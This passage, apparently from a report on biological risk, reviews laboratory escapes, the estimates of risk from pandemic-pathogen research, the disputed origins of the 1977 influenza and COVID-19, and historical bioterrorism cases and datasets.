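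The deadliest confirmed accident happened the following year in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. A secret weapons plant released anthrax into the air after a misunderstanding about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. Manheim and Lewis put the deaths at more than 100, but the best-known investigation, published in *Science* in 1994, documented at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the plant's role only in 1992.

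SARS escaped from laboratories three times in the year after the 2003 epidemic ended. A student in Singapore and a researcher in Taiwan each fell ill, and although 84 and 74 other people, respectively, may have been exposed, none of them caught the virus. The Taiwanese laboratory worked at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest containment level. In Beijing in April 2004, two researchers caught the virus and it spread to people outside the laboratory, including one researcher's mother, who died. Blacksell and colleagues give 11 cases and 747 exposed people for the Beijing escape. In all three places, the accident was discovered because somebody had a disease that had almost disappeared. Even these well-documented escapes are hard to count. Blacksell and colleagues list three, while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six, four of them from the same Chinese laboratory.

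Foot-and-mouth disease, which harms livestock but rarely people, escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England in 2007 and was discovered when cattle on nearby farms fell ill. An independent review concluded that contaminated waste had very probably leaked from old pipes between two laboratories. Farmers lost herds at four locations, and Britain's meat exports were restricted for several months.

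The laboratory escape that infected the most people happened in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019. A factory making animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria escaped in its exhaust. The accident came to light months later, when students at a neighbouring veterinary institute tested positive. Eventually 10,528 people were found to have brucellosis, which is rarely fatal but can cause long-lasting fever and joint pain.

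The two escapes with the most human victims involved anthrax and *Brucella*, which hardly ever spread from person to person. Both came from plants that handled bacteria in bulk, and everyone downwind was at risk at once. The contagious viruses infected far fewer people because health officials found the cases and stopped further spread, which can take great effort. When smallpox escaped from a Soviet weapons test in 1971, before the period these lists cover, the authorities quarantined thousands of people and vaccinated more than 50,000.

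The record is also biased towards diseases that are unusual where they occur, such as smallpox in Birmingham. If a laboratory worker started a cluster of ordinary influenza, doctors would have no reason to suspect the laboratory, so escapes of common viruses could be going unnoticed.

None of the confirmed escapes led to sustained spread. COVID-19 and the 1977 influenza, which did spread, may also have been escapes, but this is disputed. Manheim and Lewis count the 1977 influenza as an accident. Without those two, the evidence on contagious human viruses consists mainly of only four escapes, one in Birmingham and three of SARS. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of starting an epidemic, there would be about a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴) that none did.

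In 2004 and 2005, thousands of laboratories around the world received test samples containing H2N2 influenza, the type that caused the 1957 pandemic. No infections are known to have resulted. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* reports no evidence of infection among the exposed workers tested, but the group was small, and the paper concludes that the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory is unknown.

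### The dispute over potentially pandemic viruses

That unknown risk is central to a long argument about research on potential pandemic pathogens. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines these as pathogens that may be highly contagious and highly deadly and do not currently circulate in people. The argument has mostly been about laboratory-altered forms of bird flu. Supporters expect the work to help with vaccines and early warning. Critics think that one infected worker could lead to more deaths than the research could ever prevent.

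With no confirmed case to count, the two sides multiply the probabilities of the separate steps:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a laboratory infection that spreads by multiplying the infection rate by the chance that an infection spreads. They took the infection rate from American records of four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), one below the maximum, which is 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They took the chance of spread, 5 to 60 percent, from models of how influenza spreads. The product is 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. They also used records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, with about one infection per 100 full-time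 workers a year, which gives 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker per year.

They then multiplied the probability of a pandemic by the number of people it would kill. *Gain-of-Function Research*, quoting a summary by Daniel Rozell, gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths from the pandemic, and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory operates. The figure of 2,000 doesn't follow from the ranges in the summary, since 0.01 percent of 2 million is 200.

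Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose laboratory does this research, replied in 2015. He started from the same data but argued that his laboratory's special precautions make an accident there far less likely than average. He calculated that a pandemic would start there once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is about 3 million times higher than Fouchier's. Almost the entire gap comes from different assumptions about how far special precautions reduce the chance that a worker catches the virus and carries it out. The death toll doesn't affect how often a pandemic starts, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for the chance of spread, 5 to 60 percent, covers only a factor of 12. If Fouchier had accepted the 5 percent figure, he would have needed an infection rate of about one in 1.6 billion years to reach his estimate.

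Fouchier has a point that an average is a poor guide to an unusually careful laboratory. The American infections of that period were also mostly with bacteria such as *Brucella*, and their rate may not hold for influenza. But reducing the risk by a factor of several million requires safeguards that almost never fail together, and the accident record gives little reason to think such safeguards exist. SARS infected a researcher at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. In the Canadian reports for 2024, the average exposure had more than two root causes, often a human error combined with faulty equipment, poor training or weak supervision. If investigators can't tell how nearly a third of infected workers caught the disease, it is hard to be sure that the precautions cover every route.

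Fouchier's calculation may also be wrong. If there is one chance in 1,000 that he has overrated his precautions and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right, the probability of a pandemic is at least one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure. His estimate is useful as a claim that his laboratory is safer than most, but not as a probability.

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, adds up the risk from every laboratory in the field over many years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* uses Klotz's count of 14 laboratories that were working on altered bird flu viruses as of 2017. If they all continue for ten years, that is 140 laboratory-years. The chance of at least one pandemic in that time is between 1.4 and 13 percent using Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities, and about one in 240 million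 using Fouchier's. Adding up the risk is a good answer to anyone who defends the research by the safety record of a single laboratory, but it raises both estimates by the same factor and so doesn't bring them closer together.

A third estimate comes from a US government review. In 2014 the White House halted funding for some of this research, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess its risks and benefits. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives the firm's result as a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year of a pandemic from an accident, across all such research in the United States. The paper assumes that the country does a quarter of the world's research of this kind, which would make the worldwide chance 0.008 to 0.4 percent per year. It then doubles this range to 0.016 to 0.8 percent to cover deliberate misuse as well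 as accidents.

In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two of the firm's staff, acknowledge that they had little evidence to work with and call for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen.

Estimates of expected deaths depend heavily on their inputs. Gryphon estimated that an escaped strain of ordinary influenza could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Combined with the worldwide chance of an accident, that comes to between 320 and 320,000 deaths a year, well below the 1.6 million a year that Madhav and colleagues attribute to natural influenza pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby's ranges, applied to Klotz's 14 laboratories, give 2,800 to about 20 million deaths a year. The top of that range requires the worst value at every step, including a pandemic that kills 1.4 billion people. Narrowing the range much would require better data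 on laboratory infections with respiratory viruses and on how often one infected worker starts an outbreak.

### Laboratories and rules in late 2026

The total risk also depends on how many laboratories do dangerous work, and nobody has a good count. In 2010 and 2011 there were 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide. There were several thousand BSL-3 laboratories, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008, but there was no official worldwide figure.

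National trends have differed since then. The number of American organisations registered for the most dangerous agents has mostly fallen since 2015, and the number of approved staff is about a sixth lower than in 2010. Canada had a quarter more licences in 2024 than in 2016, but 93 percent of them are for the less dangerous pathogens. In the Axios article *A convergence of biological risks*, a former senior US health official said that more laboratories are now doing high-risk research and that AI lets people with limited experience attempt more, but gave no figures.

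The rules have changed more than the evidence. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review what the government calls dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new and more harmful properties. A White House policy followed in the summer of 2026, which the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 describes in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The policy bars federal money for seven classes of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Earlier rules applied to listed pathogens or those with pandemic potential, whereas this one appears to cover all pathogens. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review doubtful projects. Violators can lose their grants and be denied new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

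Some people who want tighter control have strong doubts about the policy. Lipsitch thinks it could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to deter infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so they have little to do with the pandemic risk that Lipsitch and Fouchier argued about.

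A separate draft biosafety policy, which NIH published on 19 August 2026, covers everyday accidents. It would replace guidelines that date back almost 50 years, widen their scope from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards, and ease the rules for low-risk work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out the draft, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

Both measures work mainly through American research funding. The White House would need Congress to pass a law before it could regulate privately funded research, and it has little power over laboratories funded by other governments or over secret weapons programmes like the one in Sverdlovsk. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios that an accidental release from a deliberate programme worries him more than a state's decision to use a biological weapon.

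## Pandemics of disputed origin: the 1977 influenza and COVID-19

No confirmed laboratory escape has caused a pandemic, but two pandemics of the past 75 years may have begun with research. The 1977 influenza almost certainly started with human activity, though perhaps not with a laboratory accident. The origin of COVID-19 is unknown. Research has therefore started at most two pandemics in those 75 years, or about one every 38 years, and may have started none.

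### An influenza virus from the past

In May 1977, scientists in northeast China found an H1N1 influenza virus, a type that had not circulated in people since 1957. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to WHO, so it became known as the Russian flu. By early 1978 it had reached Britain and the United States. Most people who fell ill were 26 or younger, probably because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957 and were still immune. The illness was mild. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) gives a death rate of less than 5 per 100,000 people, compared with 6 for typical seasonal influenza.

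The main evidence of human involvement is genetic. Influenza viruses make many copying errors as they multiply, and the strains that circulate in people change noticeably within a few years. If the 1977 strain had been spreading unseen for two decades, it should have looked quite different from earlier strains, but its main surface protein matched those of strains from 1948 to 1951 at all but four of 566 positions. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) describes the strain as missing decades of evolution. A virus doesn't evolve while frozen, and a frozen influenza virus would most likely have been in a laboratory freezer.

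Researchers have also considered natural explanations. Those who first noticed the match suggested that the virus might have survived in an animal in which influenza hardly changes, or frozen somewhere in nature. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading American influenza researcher, wondered whether an infection could have lain dormant in a person, but nobody had ever found influenza doing that. Pielke's *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* quotes him asking, "Had the virus been in a deep freeze?" The thought disturbed him because it implied secret experiments, perhaps with a vaccine. Each natural explanation requires influenza to do something it is not known to have done before or since.

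### Laboratory accident or vaccine trial

Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is the most likely source. Live influenza vaccines contain weakened virus, and the virus in early versions often regained its ability to cause disease. Almost 40,000 Soviet children took part in eight trials of live vaccines between 1962 and 1973, Chinese scientists also ran trials, and a live H1N1 vaccine was being mass-produced in Odessa in 1977. Many virus samples from the outbreak grew poorly at higher temperatures, a common trait of weakened vaccine strains. In a second-hand account, C. M. Chu, a former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, told the virologist Peter Palese that the virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

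Governments would have had a motive for such trials. In 1976 a swine influenza virus, also H1N1, infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The US government began a programme to vaccinate the whole country, and other governments had reason to test vaccines too.

The alternative is that the virus escaped from a laboratory. WHO ruled this out in 1978 because laboratories in the Soviet Union and China said they had either never kept H1N1 or not worked with it for a long time. These denials are weak evidence because they came from the people who would have been responsible. Rozo and Gronvall make the better objection that scientists found almost identical viruses in three parts of northeast China at nearly the same time, which is hard to explain by a single accident.

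However, *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin*, a 2024 review, reports that small genetic differences place the release about a year before the first detection. In a year, a mild illness among young people could have spread unnoticed from one laboratory to all three places. A release in 1976 would also have come soon after the Fort Dix outbreak. This timing fits a laboratory accident just as well as a vaccine trial, because the scare probably led researchers to take old H1N1 strains out of storage.

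Later work has not settled on one account. The 2024 review considers both plausible, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work. Rozo and Gronvall also consider a deliberate attack, because the Soviet Union had a huge secret weapons programme and the virus hit military academies hard. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets (76 percent) fell ill within nine days. But cadets are young and live close together, so they would have caught this virus without an attack. Experts also don't think the Soviet programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon.

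An origin in a vaccine trial would fit neither of the usual categories, natural emergence and laboratory escape. Research would have helped cause the outbreak, but the researchers would have infected the recruits on purpose, and only the spread to everyone else would have been accidental. The term "research-related" covers both a trial like this and a laboratory escape. The difference matters for prevention, because better laboratory containment would not stop a poorly weakened vaccine from spreading from volunteers to other people.

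The origin of the 1977 influenza also mattered in the argument over gain-of-function research, because critics cited the pandemic as a warning about laboratory escapes. Rozo and Gronvall, writing while the US government had halted funding for some of this research, replied that the comparison would be much less relevant if the pandemic came from a vaccine trial. They have a point about gain-of-function experiments, but the 1977 pandemic belongs in any count of pandemics caused by research as a whole.

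### The case for the Wuhan market

The COVID-19 virus has no comparable genetic clue. Its closest known relatives, found in bats in southern China and Laos, share up to 96.8 percent of its genome, which is too little for any of them to be the direct source. The virus presumably came from bats originally, but it could have reached people through the wildlife trade, through a scientist who caught it while sampling bats, or through a laboratory that was studying it.

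The fullest review of the evidence is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by its advisory group SAGO. The case for a natural origin centres on the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Chinese records list 174 people who fell ill with COVID-19 in December 2019. About a third of those with a known history had a link to the market, and many of the others lived near it.

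The main objection is that doctors were looking for cases at the market. One early rule for identifying patients counted a link to the market as evidence of the disease, which would have inflated the share of cases with such a link. The objection is weaker for the map of where patients lived, because the cases still cluster around the market when analysts exclude everyone with a known link to it. Some bias could remain if hospitals near the market were quicker to recognise the disease.

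Investigators also found the virus in 73 of 923 samples from surfaces and drains at the market. Some of the stalls with the virus contained genetic material from raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch it. WHO's advisers consider this the most compelling evidence that the virus passed from animals to people, but an infected stallholder could have left the virus in the same places. Samples from 457 animals in and around the market all tested negative, but most were not the animals suspected of passing the virus to people. They included rats, stray cats and the carcasses of sheep and rabbits. Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020, and many of the live animals had probably gone before anyone could test them.

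Another argument rests on two slightly different early versions of the virus, both found at the market. Genetic modelling suggests that they reached people separately, the first around 18 November 2019 and the second days or weeks later. Two separate introductions are easier to explain if the market held several infected animals than if one researcher fell ill. The usual reply is that one version could have evolved from the other in people before anyone noticed the outbreak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) goes further and presents a single introduction as an established fact, although WHO's advisers think the genetic evidence points to two.

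The biggest gap in the case for a market origin is that nobody has found an animal that carried the COVID-19 virus before the pandemic. When SARS reappeared in late 2003, Chinese authorities tested 18 animals from a market in Guangdong and found the virus in 14. The White House argues that such evidence for COVID-19 would have surfaced by now if it existed.

This would be a strong argument if anyone had searched properly in time. Chinese scientists told WHO's advisers about more than 32,000 animal samples, all negative, but gave few details of how they chose the animals. No results have appeared from the farms that supplied the market. One published survey included just 95 raccoon dogs, all sampled after February 2020.

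### The case for a research accident

Wuhan is home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's main centres for research on SARS-like coronaviruses. An outbreak of a new SARS-like virus in the same city is a striking coincidence. The institute also had a sample of one of the virus's closest known relatives, a bat virus that shares 96.1 percent of its genome.

Even so, the bat virus is too different to have become the pandemic virus. The pandemic virus could have escaped from the institute only if the institute held a much closer relative that it never disclosed. By 2023, US intelligence agencies had found no direct evidence that any Wuhan laboratory had the virus before the pandemic or that an accident occurred at one. Wuhan is also a large city with markets that sold wild animals, so a natural outbreak there would not be surprising.

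No outsider has been able to check what the institute held. WHO asked China for staff health records, safety audits and details of the research, and China refused. The international team that visited the institute in 2021 did not inspect it and received only verbal assurances. The lack of evidence for an accident is therefore much less informative than it would be after a real investigation.

China's secrecy is not good evidence of a laboratory accident, because a market origin would also have embarrassed officials. Chinese law prohibited the trade in wild animals at such markets, and China has also withheld information about the market's suppliers and more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients.

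The White House also points to researchers at the institute who fell ill in the autumn of 2019 with symptoms like those of COVID-19, but the reported symptoms also fit common seasonal illnesses. A 2024 review by the virologist Edward Holmes cites a private communication that one researcher named in some theories later tested negative for COVID-19, including for signs of past infection. Both the private communication and the reports of illness are weak evidence.

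Much of the public argument concerns a short section of the spike protein that helps the virus enter cells. The virus's closest known relatives lack this section, but several other coronaviruses have similar ones, so the White House is wrong to present it as something not found in nature. WHO's advisers think natural evolution readily explains it, although biology can't disprove human involvement. A natural virus can escape from a laboratory as easily as an altered one, so ruling out genetic engineering would not rule out an accident.

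### Judgements by scientists, spies and forecasters

SAGO concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests a natural origin. It could neither confirm nor rule out a research accident, and found no good evidence for deliberate manipulation or for the Chinese government's preferred explanation, imported frozen food. The report omits the names of four members. Three, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed, and the fourth resigned two weeks before publication.

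Scientists have at least partly tested the market explanation, but nobody has been able to test the laboratory one, so a finding about the available evidence is weaker than it sounds. Reactions to the report differed sharply. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) relays criticism that the report adds almost nothing new. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), Holmes and three co-authors complain that reporters give the two explanations a false balance. They think the virus most likely came from an infected animal at the market.

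Intelligence agencies are also divided. In both 2021 and 2023, the US National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured a natural origin. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident in both years, and by 2023 the Department of Energy did too. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it favoured a research-related origin. In March 2025, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 percent in 2020.

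Surveys, by contrast, have favored a natural origin. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a survey of 168 scientists and other specialists in early 2024. On average, they gave a natural origin a probability of a little over three quarters, though about a fifth of them thought an accident more likely. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, and got a similar answer.

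| Who | More likely origin | Confidence or probability |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural | Low confidence |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate confidence |
| US Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low confidence |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Research-related | Low confidence |
| BND | Laboratory | 80–95% |
| Surveyed specialists, 2024 | Natural | A little over 75% |
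| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2024 | Natural | About 75% |

In American intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or fragmentary. It doesn't correspond to a particular probability, and an agency with low confidence in a view may consider it only slightly more likely than the alternative. Counting how many agencies hold each view is also a poor way to weigh the evidence, because they share much of their information. The agencies do agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

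Debate in 2026 has added little evidence about the origin of COVID-19. In February, 23 of SAGO's 27 original members restated their conclusion in *COVID’s origins*, published in *Nature*. In June the departing US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released almost 400 pages of documents. Her office announced them under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, referring to Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious disease institute until 2022.

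DiResta (2026) argues in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* that the documents don't support that claim. It was already well known that American money reached coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, but nothing in the release identifies a virus from that research as the source of the pandemic. DiResta considers both a laboratory accident and a natural origin plausible.

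One of the documents is a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre. According to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, the assessment concluded that the Wuhan institute met every condition for a coronavirus altered by researchers to escape by accident. That finding shows an accident could have happened, which few people dispute. More records remain secret, and a retired CIA officer is challenging the government's claim that it can't release them (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

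### Putting a rate on research-related pandemics

It is possible to estimate a rate without deciding either case. Let r be the probability that the 1977 influenza came from research, and q the probability that COVID-19 did. The expected number of research-related pandemics is r + q, and dividing by the roughly 75 years since 1950 gives an annual rate:

(r + q) / 75

The genetic evidence justifies a high value for r, such as 0.9. The remaining 0.1 allows for an unknown natural explanation or an attack. The surveys suggest a value between 0.2 and 0.25 for q, while the BND's estimate suggests at least 0.8. The rate is about 1.5 percent a year (1.1 / 75) if q is 0.2 and about 2.3 percent a year (1.7 / 75) if q is 0.8.

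Five respiratory pandemics began in that time, in 1957, 1968, 1977, 2009 and 2019. Research would account for 22 percent of them with the lower value of q and 34 percent with the higher one, so natural emergence has been the more frequent source under either assumption.

Weighting by deaths makes q far more important. There is no reliable worldwide toll for 1977, and published estimates vary widely. Applying the death rate of 5 per 100,000 to a world population of about 4.2 billion gives 210,000 deaths. For COVID-19, WHO now estimates at least 20 million. Expected deaths per year are then:

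(r × 210,000 + q × 20,000,000) / 75

| q, with r = 0.9 | Research-related pandemics | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% a year, or one in 83 years | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% a year, or one in 68 years | 56,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% a year, or one in 54 years | 136,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.3% a year, or one in 44 years | 216,000 |
| 1 | 2.5% a year, or one in 39 years | 269,000 |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the frequency by about half but the expected deaths almost fourfold. Reducing r from 0.9 to zero would remove only about 2,500 deaths a year. Even if the 1977 pandemic killed five times as many people as assumed here, expected deaths for q = 0.2 would rise only from 56,000 to 66,000 a year. Both cases matter for estimating how often research starts pandemics, but the historical death toll from research depends almost entirely on COVID-19.

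These rates look more precise than they are. Even if we knew that exactly one of the two pandemics came from research, one event in 75 years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 7.4 percent a year (95 percent confidence interval). If both did, the range would be 0.3 to 9.6 percent. The uncertainty from having so few events is much larger than the uncertainty about q.

The rates also depend on the period chosen. Starting the count in 1900 would lower every rate by 40 percent, though there was hardly any virus research in the early 1900s. Past averages may also be a poor guide to the present risk. Influenza researchers in 1977 worked without modern safety rules and protective equipment, which suggests that the risk per laboratory has fallen. But more research means more opportunities for an accident, and no one knows which effect is larger.

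The count may also be too low, because escapes of common viruses can go unnoticed. Scientists recognised the 1977 virus as unusual only because it resembled strains from more than 20 years earlier.

Even with q at zero, the historical rate is 1.2 percent a year, three times the top of the range implied by Gryphon Scientific's work (0.008 to 0.4 percent a year worldwide). The two figures can both be right because Gryphon assessed a narrow class of modern experiments, while the historical rate covers every kind of research, including vaccine trials that nobody would approve today.

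### What COVID-19 shows whatever its origin

COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of the people it infected, but it killed at least 20 million people and caused economic losses of at least $11 trillion to $16 trillion. SARS, which killed about 10 percent of known patients in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people in total. One reason for the difference is that people with SARS were usually ill enough for doctors to find and isolate them, while many people with COVID-19 had mild symptoms or none and went on infecting others. Ranking the two diseases by the share of patients they killed would therefore have wrongly made SARS seem more dangerous.

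Seven years after its first known cases, COVID-19 also shows how hard it can be to find out where a pandemic began. Officials closed and disinfected the Huanan market two days after they took the first samples there, which was sensible for public health but destroyed evidence. The Chinese government controls most of the evidence that remains, and it could be blamed for either a laboratory accident or an illegal wildlife trade. The 1977 influenza is a discouraging precedent because, almost half a century later, nobody knows which laboratory or trial the virus came from, even though the genetic evidence was clear within a year.

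Tests of stored samples could still help show where COVID-19 came from. WHO's advisers recommend examining stored waste water and patient samples from East and Southeast Asia for signs of infection before December 2019, and tracing animal samples from before 2020 that may survive in veterinary and research laboratories. Testing live animals now might help prevent another outbreak, but they think it is unlikely to reveal the source of COVID-19.

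## What amateurs and small groups have done with biological agents

The public record contains no epidemic started by an amateur or a small group, but it does include hundreds of threats, a few dozen attacks and about 50 known deaths. The exact numbers vary because some researchers count hoaxes and ordinary murders and others don't.

### What the datasets count

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, last revised in 2001) is the most detailed history. Carus examined 249 alleged cases from the twentieth century involving terrorists, criminals and unidentified people, and could confirm 180. Of these, 137 were threats or hoaxes. In 10 cases somebody showed an interest in biological agents but got no further, in 12 somebody acquired an agent without using it, and in 21 somebody used one. Criminals with no political aim carried out 16 of the 21 attacks. Terrorist groups carried out the other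 five, and Carus could verify human illness in only one of those.

More than four fifths of the confirmed cases date from the 1990s, and publicity probably explains part of the rise. In February 1998 American police arrested a microbiologist with white supremacist links who had allegedly threatened to release anthrax. His anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain, but the news coverage set off a wave of hoaxes, according to *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999). The FBI opened 74 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases in 1997 and 181 in 1998, and about 80 percent were hoaxes.

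Tucker counted 121 biological incidents between 1960 and January 1999, 66 of them criminal and 55 terrorist. Eight criminal attacks hurt people, killing 29 and injuring 31. Only one terrorist attack hurt anyone, and it killed nobody.

Two later counts use a University of Maryland database that starts in 1990 and leaves out purely criminal cases. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 123 events involving biological agents up to 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. Four of those deaths seem to be counted under chemical weapons as well, since the deaths listed for each type of weapon add up to four more than the total. Many of the 123 events were plots that never became attacks. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts only 28 biological attacks and attempted attacks in the same database up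 to mid-2024. All of those since 2011 have involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Biological cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Confirmed criminal and terrorist cases, including hoaxes | 180 (21 uses) | Not totalled |
| Tucker | 1960–January 1999 | Criminal and terrorist incidents, including hoaxes | 121 | 29 |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Ideological events, including plots and threats | 123 | 19 |
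| Binder | 1990–mid-2024 | Ideological attacks and attempts | 28 | Not separated from other weapons |

The 29 deaths in criminal attacks and the 19 in ideological ones add up to 48 in about 60 years, or less than one a year. The true number must be somewhat higher, because this total leaves out purely criminal attacks since 1999 and some murders have probably gone unnoticed. Carus found that people who wanted to kill a particular person often chose a biological agent in the hope that the death would look natural. Even if the true toll were a hundred times higher, it would be tiny next to the average of 2.5 million deaths a year that Madhav and colleagues expect from natural respiratory pandemics.

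Biological attacks are a very small part of terrorism. *Going Viral*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds 38 biological attacks among the more than 200,000 events in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2019, or about 0.02 percent.

Recent cases look much like earlier ones. Binder describes a new trial database of criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, in which every biological case involved a toxin, usually ricin. In October 2026 a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted Brandon Baxter, 34, for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). This is only a charge, but a court had already convicted Baxter over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). Hoaxes also continue. A month after Baxter's indictment,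 prosecutors charged a man with sending fake poison letters to election officials (Butler, 2026, *A calculated attempt to terrorize*).

### Three attacks and the people behind them

The one terrorist attack in Tucker's count that hurt anyone was in Oregon in 1984. The Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a commune of about 2,500 people, wanted to take over the county government but didn't have the votes. Some of their leaders decided to make other voters too ill to go to the polls. The commune had a medical company with two clinics, a pharmacy and a laboratory, all under a licensed nurse. That autumn 751 people in the nearby town of The Dalles came down with *Salmonella* food poisoning. About 45 went to hospital, but nobody died, and the cult lost the election.

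*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) recounts how the attack went unrecognised for a long time. Health investigators concluded in November 1984 that restaurant staff had caused the outbreak by handling food carelessly. When a congressman publicly accused the cult three months later, many people called him paranoid. The attack was confirmed only when the commune was falling apart and members confessed to police. If they had kept quiet, the largest biological attack in American history might still be recorded as an ordinary outbreak. Smaller attacks may well be recorded that way.

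Aum Shinrikyo had much more money and skill, and wanted to kill on a huge scale as part of a plan to seize control of Japan. Its members included scientists, some with a background in microbiology, and Carus compares its resources to those of some governments. Tucker counts ten attempts by the cult to attack cities with biological agents in the early 1990s, all of which failed. Carus found no evidence that it ever produced a pathogen or toxin. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people.

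In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The political effect was out of proportion to the toll. Thirteen years later, the federal biodefence budget was nearly 11 times its size at the time of the letters, according to Tin and colleagues.

The FBI came to suspect that Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for many years at the US Army's infectious disease institute, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 2011 that the genetic findings were consistent with the government's account but did not prove it.

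If the government is right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, they are a poor guide to what amateurs can do, because he was an insider and one of the country's leading experts on anthrax. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. That count is stricter than the Maryland database's, which includes 19 deaths. If it is correct and Ivins was responsible, no amateur has killed anyone in a bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

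The other two cases don't fit the word "amateur" well either, because the Rajneeshees had a nurse, a laboratory and the backing of a whole town, and Aum had scientists. All three cases belong in a history of small groups and lone attackers, but the amateurs in the datasets are mostly people who made threats, staged hoaxes or tried to poison someone with a toxin.

### Why there have been so few attacks

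Researchers usually give four reasons why amateurs and small groups rarely carry out biological attacks. Few people want to kill indiscriminately, other weapons serve most purposes better, the work takes practical skill, and the police catch people who plan attacks. All four are probably true to some extent. Their relative importance matters a great deal for assessing the risk from AI, because AI could do far more to make up for a lack of skill than to create murderous intent.

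The evidence on motive is fairly good. In the confirmed cases where Carus could identify an aim, the most common were to frighten people (37 cases), to murder a particular person (21) and to extort money (16). Mass murder was the aim in three or four. Most groups also have supporters they would rather not kill. *Going Viral* argues that COVID-19 will have deterred such groups from using contagious agents, because it reached almost every country and nobody could have controlled where it spread.

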